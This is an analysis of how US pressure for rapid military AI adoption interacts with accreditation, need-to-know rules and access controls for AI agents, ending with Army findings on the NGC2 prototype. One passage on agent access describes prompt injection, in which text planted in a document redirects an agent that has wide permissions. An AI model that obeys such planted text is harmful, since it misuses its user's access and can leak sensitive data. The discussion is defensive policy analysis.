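# How US directives for rapid AI adoption and the competition with China loosen security controls on military AI agents

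## Accreditation, need to know and what an AI agent can reach

The US Department of Defense (DoD, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) runs AI models on networks that hold some of the government's most sensitive information. Since 2024, presidents and defense leaders have ordered it to adopt AI faster and have treated slow security approval as an advantage for China. Some of the newer systems are AI agents, which use an AI model to pursue a goal over many steps by searching data, calling software tools and acting on the results.

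Six safeguards limit the damage an AI agent can do. Access limits determine which data and tools an account can reach, and activity logging records what the account did with them. Security review looks for flaws and tampering in the software. Performance testing measures whether the agent does its job under realistic conditions. Human approval means a person must agree to an action before the agent takes it. Suppliers' limits are a model maker's terms forbidding certain uses. The Department's approval process closely checks access, logging and software, uses performance test results, and barely covers human approval or suppliers' limits.

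### How a system gets onto a defense network

Accreditation is the process of documenting and assessing a system's security risk and deciding whether to accept it. It follows the seven-step *Risk Management Framework* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body. DoD (2022) adapted the framework for military systems in a July 2022 instruction, and the Department announced a replacement in 2025. Under the 2022 text, weapons, stand-alone computers, control systems and anything else with digital capabilities need a valid authorization before they begin operating. If the system is approved, a senior official grants an authority to operate (ATO), a formal decision that its security risk is acceptable and that it may run on a government network.

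| Step | What happens | Safeguards checked |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Leaders name the responsible people and set a tolerance for risk; staff draw the system's boundary and list the information inside it | None yet, but the boundary decides what later steps examine |
| Categorize | The system's owner rates the harm if information leaked, changed or became unavailable | None directly; the rating governs how strict access limits and logging must be |
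| Select | The owner picks security controls from NIST's catalogue and tailors them | Access limits, logging and software security, on paper |
| Implement | Engineers build the controls in and document departures from the plan | The same three, in the working system |
| Assess | An assessor tests whether the controls work and reports what needs fixing | The same three, with evidence; performance tests may supply some of it |
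| Authorize | The authorizing official weighs the remaining risk and decides | No fresh check, only a judgment on the evidence |
| Monitor | Staff watch the controls, reassess them and update the file | Access limits, logging and changes to software |

Neither NIST nor the Department groups the tasks by safeguard; the last column follows from what each task covers.

One named authorizing official decides whether to grant a system an authority to operate (ATO). The official must work for the government and have relevant expertise, and cannot delegate the decision under DoD rules, though a representative can do much of the preparatory work. The Department wants these officials to come from the organizations that need the system, and not only from information-technology offices, so that whoever signs has to weigh the mission against the risk. The authorization file contains a security plan,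 the assessor's report, a list of known weaknesses with a schedule for fixing them, and the decision document. The official can grant the ATO, grant it with conditions, allow testing only, or refuse, and can withdraw the ATO later. Where the risk is high or very high, the chief information officer of the military service or agency must review the case first. By signing an ATO, the official therefore accepts the weaknesses that the assessor found and does not certify that the system is safe.

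Security authorization is separate from judging whether the system gives good answers. In developmental testing, engineers check a system against its specification while building it. In operational testing, its intended users try it under realistic conditions. DoD says the framework informs both but "will not replace these processes." Programs must give their cybersecurity test results to the authorizing official, but the seven steps set no passing score for accuracy. A language model that invented a grid reference one time in fifty could be authorized with every security control in order, because a wrong answer from a correctly configured server is not a failed control.

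Accreditation mostly doesn't cover human approval or suppliers' limits. No task in the 2022 instruction requires an assessor to check that a person approves each of an agent's actions. A program could add this, since the NIST catalogue includes an optional control that requires two people to approve chosen commands. A supplier's limits are in its contract and usage policy, which no task requires the assessor to test. The catalogue was not designed for agents. NIST invited comment on a concept paper about "overlays" for AI systems, meaning ready-made sets of tailored controls, only in August 2025. This suggests that assessors had until then been adapting the general catalogue themselves.

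Software components and outside services below the level of a whole system do not need their own ATO. They go through selected assessments under a procedure called "Assess Only." A significant change to an authorized system, however, requires its owner to go back through the framework. An agent added to a data platform that already has an ATO could plausibly be treated as either a component or a significant change. DoD leaves the details of what counts as a significant change to an online guide that requires a Department-approved credential, so outsiders cannot easily tell how officials would decide.

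Repeating all seven steps for every network would be slow, so reciprocity lets one organization accept another's security assessment instead of redoing it. DoD tells authorizing officials to promote this as much as possible. When the Department's senior risk committee accepts a risk on behalf of the whole enterprise, a receiving organization cannot refuse to deploy the system. Reciprocity saves work with ordinary software, because the same program behaves in much the same way on another server. But much of an agent's risk lies in the data it can reach, which differ from site to site. The first site's report covers the agent as connected there, so the second site's official has to examine the new connections or take them on trust.

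Continuous authority to operate (cATO) deals with updates by letting an organization keep assessing and deploying subsystems inside its boundary, according to DoD's *cATO Evaluation Criteria*. DoD's *Continuous Authorization Implementation Guide* describes the change as a move away from assessment at a single point in time. In DoD's *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)* (2022), David McKeown, then the Department's senior information security officer, complained that programs concentrated on obtaining an ATO and fell short at monitoring risk afterwards. He offered a standing approval to systems whose owners met three conditions. They must monitor all their security controls, as close to real time as they can, and feed the results to a dashboard. They must be able to respond to attacks as they happen, which takes more than scanning and patching. They must also build their software using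 an approved development pipeline design, so that they know where its components come from. The approval has no expiry date and lasts as long as the monitoring holds up. A system that loses it can keep its underlying ATO.

McKeown called the status a privilege, and on paper it demands more of a program than an ordinary ATO does, so it would be a mistake to read it as a loosening. But it does rely less on the check before release and more on the check during use, which depends heavily on what the dashboard displays. A dashboard can show that access limits work as configured, but it does not by itself show whether the configuration gives an agent more access than its task requires.

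### Clearance, need to know and need to share

Access limits on a network are the technical version of an older rule about people. A security clearance is a finding that somebody is eligible for information up to a certain level, but it doesn't grant access on its own. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classified information, sets three conditions for access: a favorable decision on eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know the information. President Clinton drew the same distinction in *Access to Classified Information* (Federal Register, 1995). There, "need for access" concerns a level of classification, while "need-to-know" concerns specific information and is decided by an authorized holder of that information. That holder could be a colleague who knew both the document and the person asking for it. The 2009 definition, reproduced in NIST's *need-to-know*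 glossary entry, requires only a determination "within the executive branch" and is vaguer about who makes it.

But the 2009 order also tells agencies to make classified information accessible "to the maximum extent possible" to people who meet the three conditions. This is close to need to share, the principle that information should be available to cleared users unless there is a reason to withhold it. The long debate over need to know and need to share has mostly been about whether the person requesting information or the person refusing it has to justify their position.

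After the attacks of September 11, 2001, opinion moved sharply toward sharing information. The 9/11 Commission described intelligence that the National Security Agency (NSA) had never distributed and that would have helped identify the hijacker Nawaf al Hazmi in January 2000. Other agencies could have had it if they had asked, but none did. The commission objected that need to know assumes officials can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. It wanted databases that users could search across agencies, with controls on the data instead of on entry to the whole network, and with an audit trail for queries. Congress mandated steps toward sharing terrorism-related information in its 2004 intelligence reform act, according to the Center for Public Integrity. In December 2010 the White House cited "considerable improvement" over the decade in *U.S. Government Mitigation Efforts in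 Light of the Recent Unlawful Disclosure* (2010).

A leak prompted that fact sheet. Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, had copied State Department cables and other files from SIPRNet, the Department's secret-level network, and passed them to WikiLeaks. By March 2011 the Department had disabled writing to removable media on most SIPRNet terminals, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Agencies Boost Surveillance of Classified Networks* (2011). DVIDS, the military's media service, reported from a Senate hearing that the Department's reviews had found field units relying too heavily on such media and few ways to monitor users. President Obama then ordered insider-threat programs and user monitoring, while keeping sharing as one of "twin goals," in the Federal Register's *Structural Reforms To Improve the Security of Classified Networks* (2011). The White House's *Safeguarding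 the U.S. Government's Classified Information and Networks* traced the reforms to the WikiLeaks disclosures. Later leaks also led to tighter controls. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large store of the agency's documents, and the NSA began to require two people for some of its administrators' work. In 2023 Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman who maintained computer systems, posted intelligence documents in an online chat group, and the Pentagon cut its distribution lists for briefings. All three leakers had valid clearances and could open far more than their work required. The Department's data rules of January 2026 moved back toward sharing.

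### When the reader is an agent

Executive Order 13526 gives access to "a person." An AI agent has no clearance, signs no nondisclosure agreement and cannot be imprisoned, so it isn't obvious whose need to know should count when it opens a file. The easiest option is to count the user's. With inherited permissions, the agent can reach everything its user can reach. When it requests a document, the document store checks whether the user's account has access. Nobody has to set up new accounts or write new rules. The agent also cannot open anything its user could not, and this protection is probably a large part of the design's appeal.

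An account's permissions are usually much wider than its owner's need to know. Administrators grant access by unit, role or project folder because they don't have time to decide document by document.

Suppose a planner at a regional command has a week to draft an evacuation plan for one port. Her account can open 40,000 documents because she belongs to several groups that share folders, but only 200 of them bear on the port. She reads about 30 documents a day, so in five working days she would see at most 150 that she had no need to know. An agent with the same permissions can search all 40,000 in one run, including 39,800 that have nothing to do with the port, such as personnel inquiries, another team's target lists or a partner government's private complaints.

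Her permissions are the same in both cases, and no access control has failed. But her working hours used to limit how much she could read with those permissions. Leaving the folders open was a tolerable shortcut while nobody had time to read them. People's limited time and attention had partly enforced need to know. Because no one ever recorded this limit as a control, it would not appear in any security plan, and an assessor would have no reason to notice its loss.

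Search engines have covered shared drives for years, but they return a list, and the planner still has to choose, open and read the documents. With an AI agent, software in many designs ranks the documents against a query and passes only the best matches to the model. The agent can, however, run hundreds of queries, follow up on each, and combine facts from files that no one person would have read together. The resulting summary may be more sensitive than any of its sources, and may reach colleagues who could not have opened the originals.

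The history of leaks is a better objection. Manning took hundreds of thousands of documents and cannot have read most of them, so a lack of time plainly doesn't stop someone who only wants to copy files. It did limit ordinary users, and it made leakers easier to spot once someone was monitoring, because an account that opens 40,000 files in an afternoon looks suspicious. If agents open that many every morning, such activity becomes a much weaker warning sign. Logs also become less useful, because with inherited permissions they may record every query under the planner's name, without separating her searches from the agent's. A leak also no longer requires a disloyal user. An agent can mistake text inside a document for an instruction, a weakness engineers call prompt injection, and an outsider who gets such text into one of the 40,000 files could use the agent's wide access for other purposes.

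The alternative is to give the agent its own identity and hold it to least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its present task requires. For the port plan, the system would issue the agent a credential that covers the relevant documents and expires when the plan is done. A careful design would also check the planner's own permissions, so that the agent gets only access that she has and the task requires, and would log the agent, the planner and the task separately. In practice the credential would cover folders, not single documents. If the relevant folders hold 1,500 documents, the agent can still reach 1,300 that it does not need, far fewer than 39,800.

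But the 9/11 Commission's objection applies to least privilege too, because whoever sets that scope has to know beforehand which documents a task will need. If the only report of mines in the harbor channel sits in a logistics folder that nobody thought to include, the agent will not find it, and the planner won't know to ask. An agent with the planner's full permissions might well find it. This is a serious argument for wide access, and a stronger one for agents than for people, since an agent can ask the questions that no one had time to ask in January 2000.

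The commission's proposal suggests a compromise between the two. The commission wanted each report to circulate first in its most shareable form, without sources and methods, and users to query for the rest. The network would apply its rules to each request and record it in an audit trail. An agent could work the same way, searching summaries widely and requesting the full text of only the few documents that matter. Someone would have to prepare summaries for every data source, write the rules and settle doubtful requests. Inherited permissions don't require that staff and time, an obvious advantage in any program under orders to field agents quickly.

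## 2024 and 2025: from guarded acceleration to removing barriers

### Slow approvals and the argument about China

By 2024, software companies, program managers and the Department's leaders largely agreed that accreditation took too long and that offices repeated each other's work. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found no reliable figures on how long approvals take, but it explains where the repetition comes from. The Department's chief information officer delegates to the services and commands the power to accept risk, and they divide it among authorizing officials by mission or technology. The Air Force alone has had more than two dozen of these officials, with different forms and expectations. NIST's catalogue lists over 1,000 controls, and officials rarely write down which ones they will require. There is also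 no accessible directory of who can approve what, so a team with a new product looks for any official with the authority and the time. Insiders call this "authorizing official shopping." It gives the team a reason to prefer an official who asks for little, so the old procedure could be slow without being strict.

Carroll also describes mismatched incentives. An authorizing official answers for data breaches but not for late delivery. A program manager's superiors want working equipment on time and within budget, and the manager gets no credit for avoiding a breach. Each can blame a delay on the other or on the contractor's paperwork.

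Reciprocity reduced the repetition less than many managers expected, because an authorization covers the people, data and procedures around a piece of software as well as the code. A unit that uses the same software for another mission generally needs its own ATO. If the system handles sensitive compartmented information, meaning intelligence whose sources need special protection, an official with authority from the intelligence agencies must also approve it. Carroll treats these extra approvals mainly as friction, but they have some value for an AI agent because each one is a chance to check what the agent can access at the new site.

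In 2024 the Department of Defense tried to make it harder for officials to reject each other's security test results. On May 2, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed a one-page memorandum, *Resolving Risk Management Framework and Cybersecurity Reciprocity Issues* (2024). She expected officials to reuse each other's results "except when the cybersecurity risk is too great." If two officials disagreed and their own chief information officers could not settle it, both had to take the dispute to the Department's chief information officer, who reported to Hicks every month. John Sherman, who held that post, gave the example of a product that the Air Force has approved and the Navy wants to use. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon issues new guidance to address industry gripes about ATO process* (2024), he said the Navy should accept the Air Force's evidence unless it finds "a tangible, substantive reason"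 to doubt it. He also said his office had heard enough anecdotes about delay and needed actual examples.

Hicks left every control in place, including the first assessment and a second official's power to say no. But an official who wanted to repeat the assessment now had to justify doing so, whereas before, the program had to persuade the official not to repeat it. This is the same argument as the one between need to know and need to share, but about assessors instead of document holders.

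It is hard to say which official first argued that such delay helps China. An early version of the argument came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired. The commission's *Second Quarter Recommendations* (2020) said that the Department's methods for clearing outside software, "sometimes taking more than a year, cannot keep pace." The commissioners wanted the Department to "move faster than our competitors" and recommended reciprocity as the default, four years before Hicks ordered it. They did not name China in that passage. Their final report, in March 2021, called for the Department to be "AI-ready" by 2025, and Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021) presented the report as a finding about China.

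Outside experts tied accreditation to the rivalry with China. Dan Patt recommended ATO reciprocity to the House Armed Services Committee in testimony about "long-term strategic competition" with the country. *Compiling Advantage*, a memo he later wrote with Ellen Lord, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, put the "mishandled" ATO process first among the bottlenecks that the Department had to remove to compete with its adversaries. But a year's wait for accreditation helps China only if it harms the United States more than a skipped check would, or if the Chinese military fields comparable software sooner. The commission's 2020 passage gave no figure for how long China takes.

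### October 2024: speed with conditions

President Biden accepted the case for speed but attached conditions. In the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, Biden (2024) warned that the government risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" if it failed to act with "responsible speed." The public text does not name China. A classified annex deals with adversaries' use of AI.

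The memorandum applied to national security systems, which are the computers and networks that agencies use for intelligence, military command, weapons or classified information. Biden told every agency with AI on such systems to accelerate the "responsible approval" of AI and the accreditation of the systems that use it. He set no deadline and did not authorize anyone to skip an assessment. For purchasing, he gave the Department and the office of the Director of National Intelligence 30 days to form a working group, which had until day 210 to recommend rules for buying AI faster while keeping checks on safety. He also put the chief AI officers of the main security agencies into a group that would look for ways to align their accreditation policies.

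He wanted general-purpose AI tools that several agencies could share, with "appropriate controls on sensitive data," and policies that accounted for the difficulties of classification. Vergun reports in *DOD, Partners Find Data Sharing Challenging* that Bill Streilein, chief technology officer of the Department's AI office, similarly said that classification held up sharing with companies and allies more because of policy than technology.

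Biden's memorandum also gave a warning relevant to need to know. AI systems had already extracted hidden information from redacted and anonymized data, so he told the Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to consider whether their protections for classified information were robust enough. He also listed the risk of "data spillage," in which a model trained on classified material reveals it on a network where it does not belong. The National Security Agency's director, who oversees the security of these systems, had 150 days to issue minimum cybersecurity guidance for AI. None of these provisions specified which files an agent may open on its user's behalf.

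The conditions were mostly in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). Under it, agencies could not use AI for nine purposes. Six of the prohibitions protect individuals. Agencies may not:

- track people solely because they exercise constitutional rights
- unlawfully suppress free speech or access to a lawyer
- unlawfully disadvantage people for traits such as religion or ethnicity
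- infer someone's emotions without a lawful and justified reason
- deduce someone's religion, ethnicity or politics from biometrics alone
- make the final decision on someone's immigration status

The other three concern military and intelligence work. Agencies may not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight. They may not circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without a sufficient warning to readers. And they may not remove the human from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

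Agencies could lawfully use AI in other risky ways if they followed a set of minimum practices. The framework called a use "high-impact" when AI output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to national security, safety or civil rights. Examples were labelling someone a terrorist or an insider threat, and using AI alone to produce finished intelligence. Autonomous weapons stayed under a separate Department directive.

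Before using a high-impact system, an agency had to write down its purpose, benefits and likely failures, assess the quality of its data, and test it in a realistic setting. If the tests did not confirm that the system worked and that its risks were under control, the agency was not supposed to use it. Where practicable, someone outside the development team also had to evaluate it. Operators needed training on that system, someone had to be clearly accountable for its decisions, and staff had to keep monitoring it after release. These practices filled much of the gap that accreditation leaves in performance testing and human approval.

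An agency's chief AI officer could also waive one of these practices for one system for up to a year, and renew the waiver, after finding in writing that compliance would increase certain risks or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations." The officer could not delegate this decision. Agency leaders had to be told of a waiver immediately, and the department head and the president's national security adviser within three days. The Department had to publish the number of its waivers every year. The waiver power did not cover the nine prohibited uses.

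An agent that searches documents, like the port planner's, might have fallen outside the minimum practices. Its summary would have counted as high-impact only if it became a principal basis for a dangerous decision. Even then, the practices concerned the quality of the output and the supervision of its use, so an agency could have followed them all and still let the agent read all 39,800 irrelevant files.

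### January to April 2025: three executive orders

Biden had issued the memorandum to carry out a section of Executive Order 14110, his 2023 order on AI safety. Trump revoked that order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). According to a summary by ETO AGORA (2025), a database of AI laws and policies, he directed an immediate review of policies stemming from the revoked order and the suspension or revision of any that conflicted with his own. He set a goal of American "dominance" in AI and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan for it.

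Executive Order 14179 did not cancel Biden's memorandum and framework by name, although both were obvious candidates for the review. The duty to follow the minimum practices, due to begin in late April 2025, therefore formally survived, but officials deciding how much work to put into it had little reason to think it would last. The next presidential memorandum on the subject, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, came only in 2026. The order therefore weakened the political backing for performance testing and human oversight without removing a specific control from any defense network.

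The rules for ordinary government systems changed sooner. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies, had 60 days to revise Biden's guidance on using and buying AI (Akin, 2025). The replacements it issued in April 2025 pressed agencies to adopt AI faster but kept minimum practices for high-impact uses, including testing before deployment. At a panel that spring, Wallace Coggins, an AI official at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, welcomed a shift "from risk aversion toward accelerated, safe adoption" (Shinego, *Defense Officials Outline AI's Strategic Role in National Security*). Bianca Herlory, the Joint Staff's AI lead, thought the guidance fitted the Department's existing strategies well. OMB's guidance does not govern national security systems, so it signaled a direction for classified networks without setting new procedures for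 them.

Executive Order 14243, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos* (Trump, 2025), which Trump signed on March 20, directly targeted access limits. It required agency heads to give federal officials "full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records," along with the software and systems that hold them. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Eliminates Information Silos* (2025), adds that agencies should share and consolidate such records internally and with each other. Agency heads also had to rescind or change guidance that stood in the way, and to report on whether their policies led them to classify more than necessary. The stated reason for the order was waste, fraud and abuse, not competition with China.

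This order did remove controls, because when an agency deletes a rule against sharing a set of records, no later check takes its place. The order covered only unclassified information, but the Department's unclassified records include medical files, pay data and supply shipments, which together can reveal a good deal about a unit's readiness. An AI agent that inherited a fraud investigator's permissions could read them all. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, objected that the order went against best practice in data security and served deportation goals at the expense of privacy. In December 2025, Representative Houchin introduced *H.R. 6749* (2025) in the U.S. House of Representatives to write the order into law, which would prevent a later president from simply revoking it.

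The administration then turned to purchasing. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already told contracting officers to use rapid buying tools for software. On April 9, Trump signed Executive Order 14265, *Modernizing Defense Acquisitions and Spurring Innovation in the Defense Industrial Base*. He gave Hegseth 60 days to plan a reform that would favor commercial products, cut duplicate approvals and reward staff who take risks. He also favored "other transactions," flexible agreements that sit outside most standard procurement rules. These agreements contain only the cybersecurity clauses that the parties write in, rather than the set that comes with a standard defense contract. This could weaken security review at the supplier's end, depending on the negotiators.

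The April order did not change the authorizing official's powers, so a program could buy faster but still had to go through the same authorization process. Liz Young McNally of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, called the ATO "a tremendous barrier" that month but added that "the intent behind it is good," Defense One (2025) reported. Carroll's account of the incentives suggests that the order sharpened the conflict between program managers and authorizing officials by giving only the managers more reason to hurry.

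### Software Fast Track and the cut to the test office

On April 23, 2025, Katie Arrington, the Department's acting chief information officer, said that a new procedure called Software Fast Track would use AI tools to shorten accreditation, which took months or years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Arrington said a company would submit software bills of materials, which list the components inside a product, for its test and production environments, along with one from an independent party. AI tools would check them against the Department's requirements, and a product that passed would receive a provisional ATO without the usual wait for a person to read the file. Her office had 90 days to work out the details.

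In a memorandum on supply-chain risk from the same period, the Department of Defense complained that authorization hindered deployment and that it lacked "sufficient visibility" into the security of its technology suppliers. Software Fast Track was supposed to help with both problems. A bill of materials can expose a component with a known flaw or from a suspect source that a form filled in by hand would miss. This strengthens security review, so the change was not simply a loosening. But the bill lists only a product's components, and an agent built entirely from sound components can still have access to the wrong folders. Whether the fast track removed a control or only a delay therefore depends on what human assessors used to notice besides the components. Judging by Carroll's evidence, this varied a great deal from office to office.

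The services were rewriting their own procedures at the same time. The U.S. Army's *Risk Management Framework Modernization* (2025), dated May 2, replaced a memorandum on the same subject that was less than six months old.

The most severe cut of 2025 was to performance testing. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 to judge whether major systems work for real users under realistic conditions. The office approves test plans and reports to both Congress and the Secretary. In late May 2025 Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, and ended its contractor support. His reasons were cost and faster delivery, not competition with China. He said an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require, and that the change would save about $300 million a year.

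The law still requires the office to report on any major program on its oversight list before full production. Hegseth formally removed no control, but he halved the staff who apply it. The cut came soon after the office issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee critical programs.

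The services generally run the trials themselves while the central office mostly observes, but an independent observer matters most when the service running a trial also wants the system. The cut's effect on AI agents is harder to judge. The office concentrates on large programs, and many agents arrive as commercial software services that would probably never have reached its oversight list. For those agents, the cut matters mainly because it leaves the Department with fewer people who know how to design a test.

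### The AI Action Plan names the rival

On July 23, the White House published the action plan that Trump had ordered in January, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The plan openly addressed rivalry with China, including Chinese influence in international standards bodies and the evaluation of Chinese AI models. It also proposed that the Department and the intelligence agencies regularly compare their AI adoption with that of competitors and adversaries, and adjust their programs accordingly. This made other countries' pace a measure of American performance, and a military can do well on that measure by deploying systems, whether or not they are secure.

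The plan removed no controls from defense networks, and several of its proposals would add some. The White House proposed a virtual proving ground for military AI and autonomous systems, high-security data centers for military and intelligence work, and more research into controlling AI systems and making them robust. The proving ground, proposed two months after Hegseth ordered cuts to the test office, would restore some capacity for performance testing. Unlike his order, though, it was only a recommendation, and the first step was to work out what such a facility would need.

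The plan emphasizes China far more than the other documents from 2025. The three executive orders do not name China, and the Department's memoranda on software and testing mainly cite delay, cost and adversaries in general. Outside government, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* contrasted a Department "stuck in experimentation mode" with accelerating adoption in China. Leaders gave rivalry with China as their reason for wanting AI quickly, but the orders that changed procedures relied mostly on older complaints about bureaucracy that would have existed without that rivalry, so the 2025 texts are limited evidence of motive.

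### September 2025: a new accreditation procedure

On September 24, 2025, the Department announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, a successor to the Risk Management Framework. The Department said the old framework relied on static checklists and manual work that slowed delivery and left systems vulnerable. The new procedure has five phases instead of seven steps, and its ten principles include automation, critical controls, continuous monitoring and reciprocity. The matching in the table is based on the Department's short description of each phase.

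| Old steps | New phase | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare, Categorize, Select | Design | Engineers build security into the architecture from the start; a set of critical controls gets priority over the full catalogue |
| Implement | Build | Teams carry out the secure design as the system reaches initial operating capability, when the first units can use it |
| Assess | Test | Testers validate and stress the system before it reaches full operating capability |
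| Authorize | Onboard | No phase carries the name of the decision; automated monitoring starts at deployment and supports a standing authorization |
| Monitor | Operations | Dashboards and alerts report in real time, where many programs used to reassess at intervals |

Federal law still requires a government official to make the formal decision, as Carroll explains. But the emphasis moved further toward the continuous ATO.

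The order of the phases matters more than their number. Under the 2022 instruction, assessment precedes authorization, and authorization precedes operation. In the new description, a system reaches initial operating capability during Build, and comprehensive testing must finish before full operating capability. Taken literally, this means the first units could be using an agent while testers are still examining it. The Department may not have meant this, since it can still require authorization before first use, and the old rules already allowed limited permission for testing. Detailed instructions would have to settle the question. If they follow the literal reading, the change would remove a check before use as well as reduce delay.

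Prioritizing critical controls is also a trade-off. It addresses the complaint that programs had to guess which controls an official cared about, but controls left off the list will get less attention. For an AI agent, it matters a great deal whether the list includes a limit tied to the agent's task or only a working login for its user.

Practice changed slowly. In August 2026, almost a year after the announcement, Carroll still described the ATO as a major operational impediment and still based her account of the division of roles on the 2022 instruction. In her view, reforms had barely changed the first half of the process, in which a newcomer searches for an official, waits for portal credentials and tries to learn what the official wants.

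Officials had a reasonable case that automated, continuous checks would be both faster and safer. A paper assessment describes a system on one day, and modern software may change the following week. A scanner can check again after every change, and faster approval gets security fixes to users sooner. At the Billington Cybersecurity Summit, Arrington again argued for automation and AI in the ATO process, according to ExecutiveGov's *Government Leaders Discuss Using AI to Streamline ATO Review*. Much of the evidence came from people who had been through the old process. In *The Pentagon's software approval process is broken. Here's how to fix it*, Hunt (2025) drew on approvals she had sought across the Air Force, Army and Marine Corps, and found the principles sound but the practice a "procedural obstacle course." Carroll adds that assessors rarely know the new software, the threats to it,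 the mission and the procedure all at once, so the checklist often produces "compliance theater." If so, replacing some of those checks with automated ones sacrifices less security than it seems to.

The best criticism comes from people who also want reform. Carroll recommends continuous attacks by AI "red teams," which probe a system as an enemy would, but she also lists the risks of using AI in accreditation. A pooled store of every system's weaknesses would be valuable to an intruder. Staff may defer to a tool because it is convenient, and the tool may be wrong. She would at first limit AI agents that share assessments between agencies to low-risk, unclassified systems, and would permanently exclude them from nuclear command. She also rejects a proposal from the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel, to skip compliance work before authorization, because no financial penalty can undo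 a leak from a system that nobody assessed.

Automation can also remove people from several stages at once. The Department later began a pilot in which AI agents do part of the ATO paperwork, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*. If those agents were combined with a review tool like the one Arrington described, one AI system would draft the security file and another would check it before an official signed. The official would still be legally responsible but might be the first person to read the file closely, and the Department's incentives now favor a quick signature. Continuous monitoring also would not flag an agent whose approved access is too wide. That same September, Army reviewers found gaps in far more basic access and logging controls in a command system that contractors had built quickly.

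## September 2025: what Army reviewers found in a fast-built command system

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the Army's replacement for the separate programs its units use to direct artillery, supplies and airspace. It connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders through a shared store of data, which users open with applications on tablets and field computers. In July 2025 the Army awarded $99.6 million over 11 months to Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, and its partners, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025). The team, which included Microsoft and the data analytics company Palantir, was to build a prototype for the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado. The agreement was an "other transaction," the flexible kind of contract Trump had favored in his April order.

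The system has four layers. Radios and satellite links carry information, computers and cloud services store it, a data layer puts it into a common form, and applications let soldiers use it. *Next Generation Command and Control prototype to be developed for U.S. Army* (Taylor, 2025) describes a design that joins data streams, from sensor readings to supply updates, across secure and unclassified networks. Commanders disliked the older systems because those systems did not share data. But the separation probably had an unplanned security benefit, since a supply clerk's account gave no access to the artillery system. Once the Army pooled the data, only access rules in the new software could keep the clerk out of the artillery data.

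Anduril said it had a prototype working in a field test eight weeks after the award. Its networking software had already been part of an Army experiment earlier that year, and the award followed an 18-month competitive evaluation, but the company had little time to adapt the software to a whole division. Zach Kramer, who ran Anduril's mission command office, said the company would release the software and improve it in steps rather than wait to build "some sort of perfect system," as quoted in Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025).

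### The memo of September 5

About seven weeks after the Army announced the award, Gabriele Chiulli signed a memo on the prototype's security. Chiulli was the prototype's authorizing official and chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer. The trade publication Breaking Defense obtained the memo and was first to report on it, in Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. Reuters also saw the memo, and its article *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025) gave the fullest account of the findings.

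Access limits had failed most completely. Any authorized user could reach every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or operational need. The platform lacked role-based access control, which limits what people can open based on their jobs, according to *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2*, a report from the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua. This was worse than the port planner's overfull folders, because her access at least depended on her groups, while the prototype's users only had to log in.

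The platform also did not log what users did, so the Army could not have noticed someone exploiting the open access or worked out afterwards what that person had taken. Either gap is serious alone, but together they left the Army without the usual remedy for each. An organization that shares data widely can deter misuse with an audit trail, as the 9/11 Commission proposed, and one with poor logs can restrict what each account opens.

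The third gap was that the platform hosted third-party applications the Army had not assessed for security. Reviewers found 25 high-severity code vulnerabilities in one of them and more than 200 vulnerabilities in each of three others. The Army had not yet determined how many of those 600 or more were serious. Code scanners commonly report minor flaws and false alarms along with dangerous ones, so the higher counts do not necessarily mean greater risk.

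Chiulli concluded that an adversary might gain lasting access undetected and that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk." If Chiulli used that term as the Department's 2022 instruction uses it, the memo sent the case for review to Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor.

The published findings do not cover performance testing, human approval or suppliers' limits, but that omission is not evidence that these were sound. Some performance evidence came from Anduril itself, which on September 30 described a live-fire exercise in which soldiers fired 26 howitzer missions with the new system. The company said they were much faster than crews using the old one. Anduril's account and the memo could both be accurate, because an artillery crew can fire quickly on a network that anyone with a login can read.

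### What the companies and the Army replied

Anduril did not deny the findings, but called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. That may well be true, but it does not address most of the memo. The code flaws the memo counted were in third-party applications, and even a platform with no flaws in its code can show every user everything if nobody has set up the access rules.

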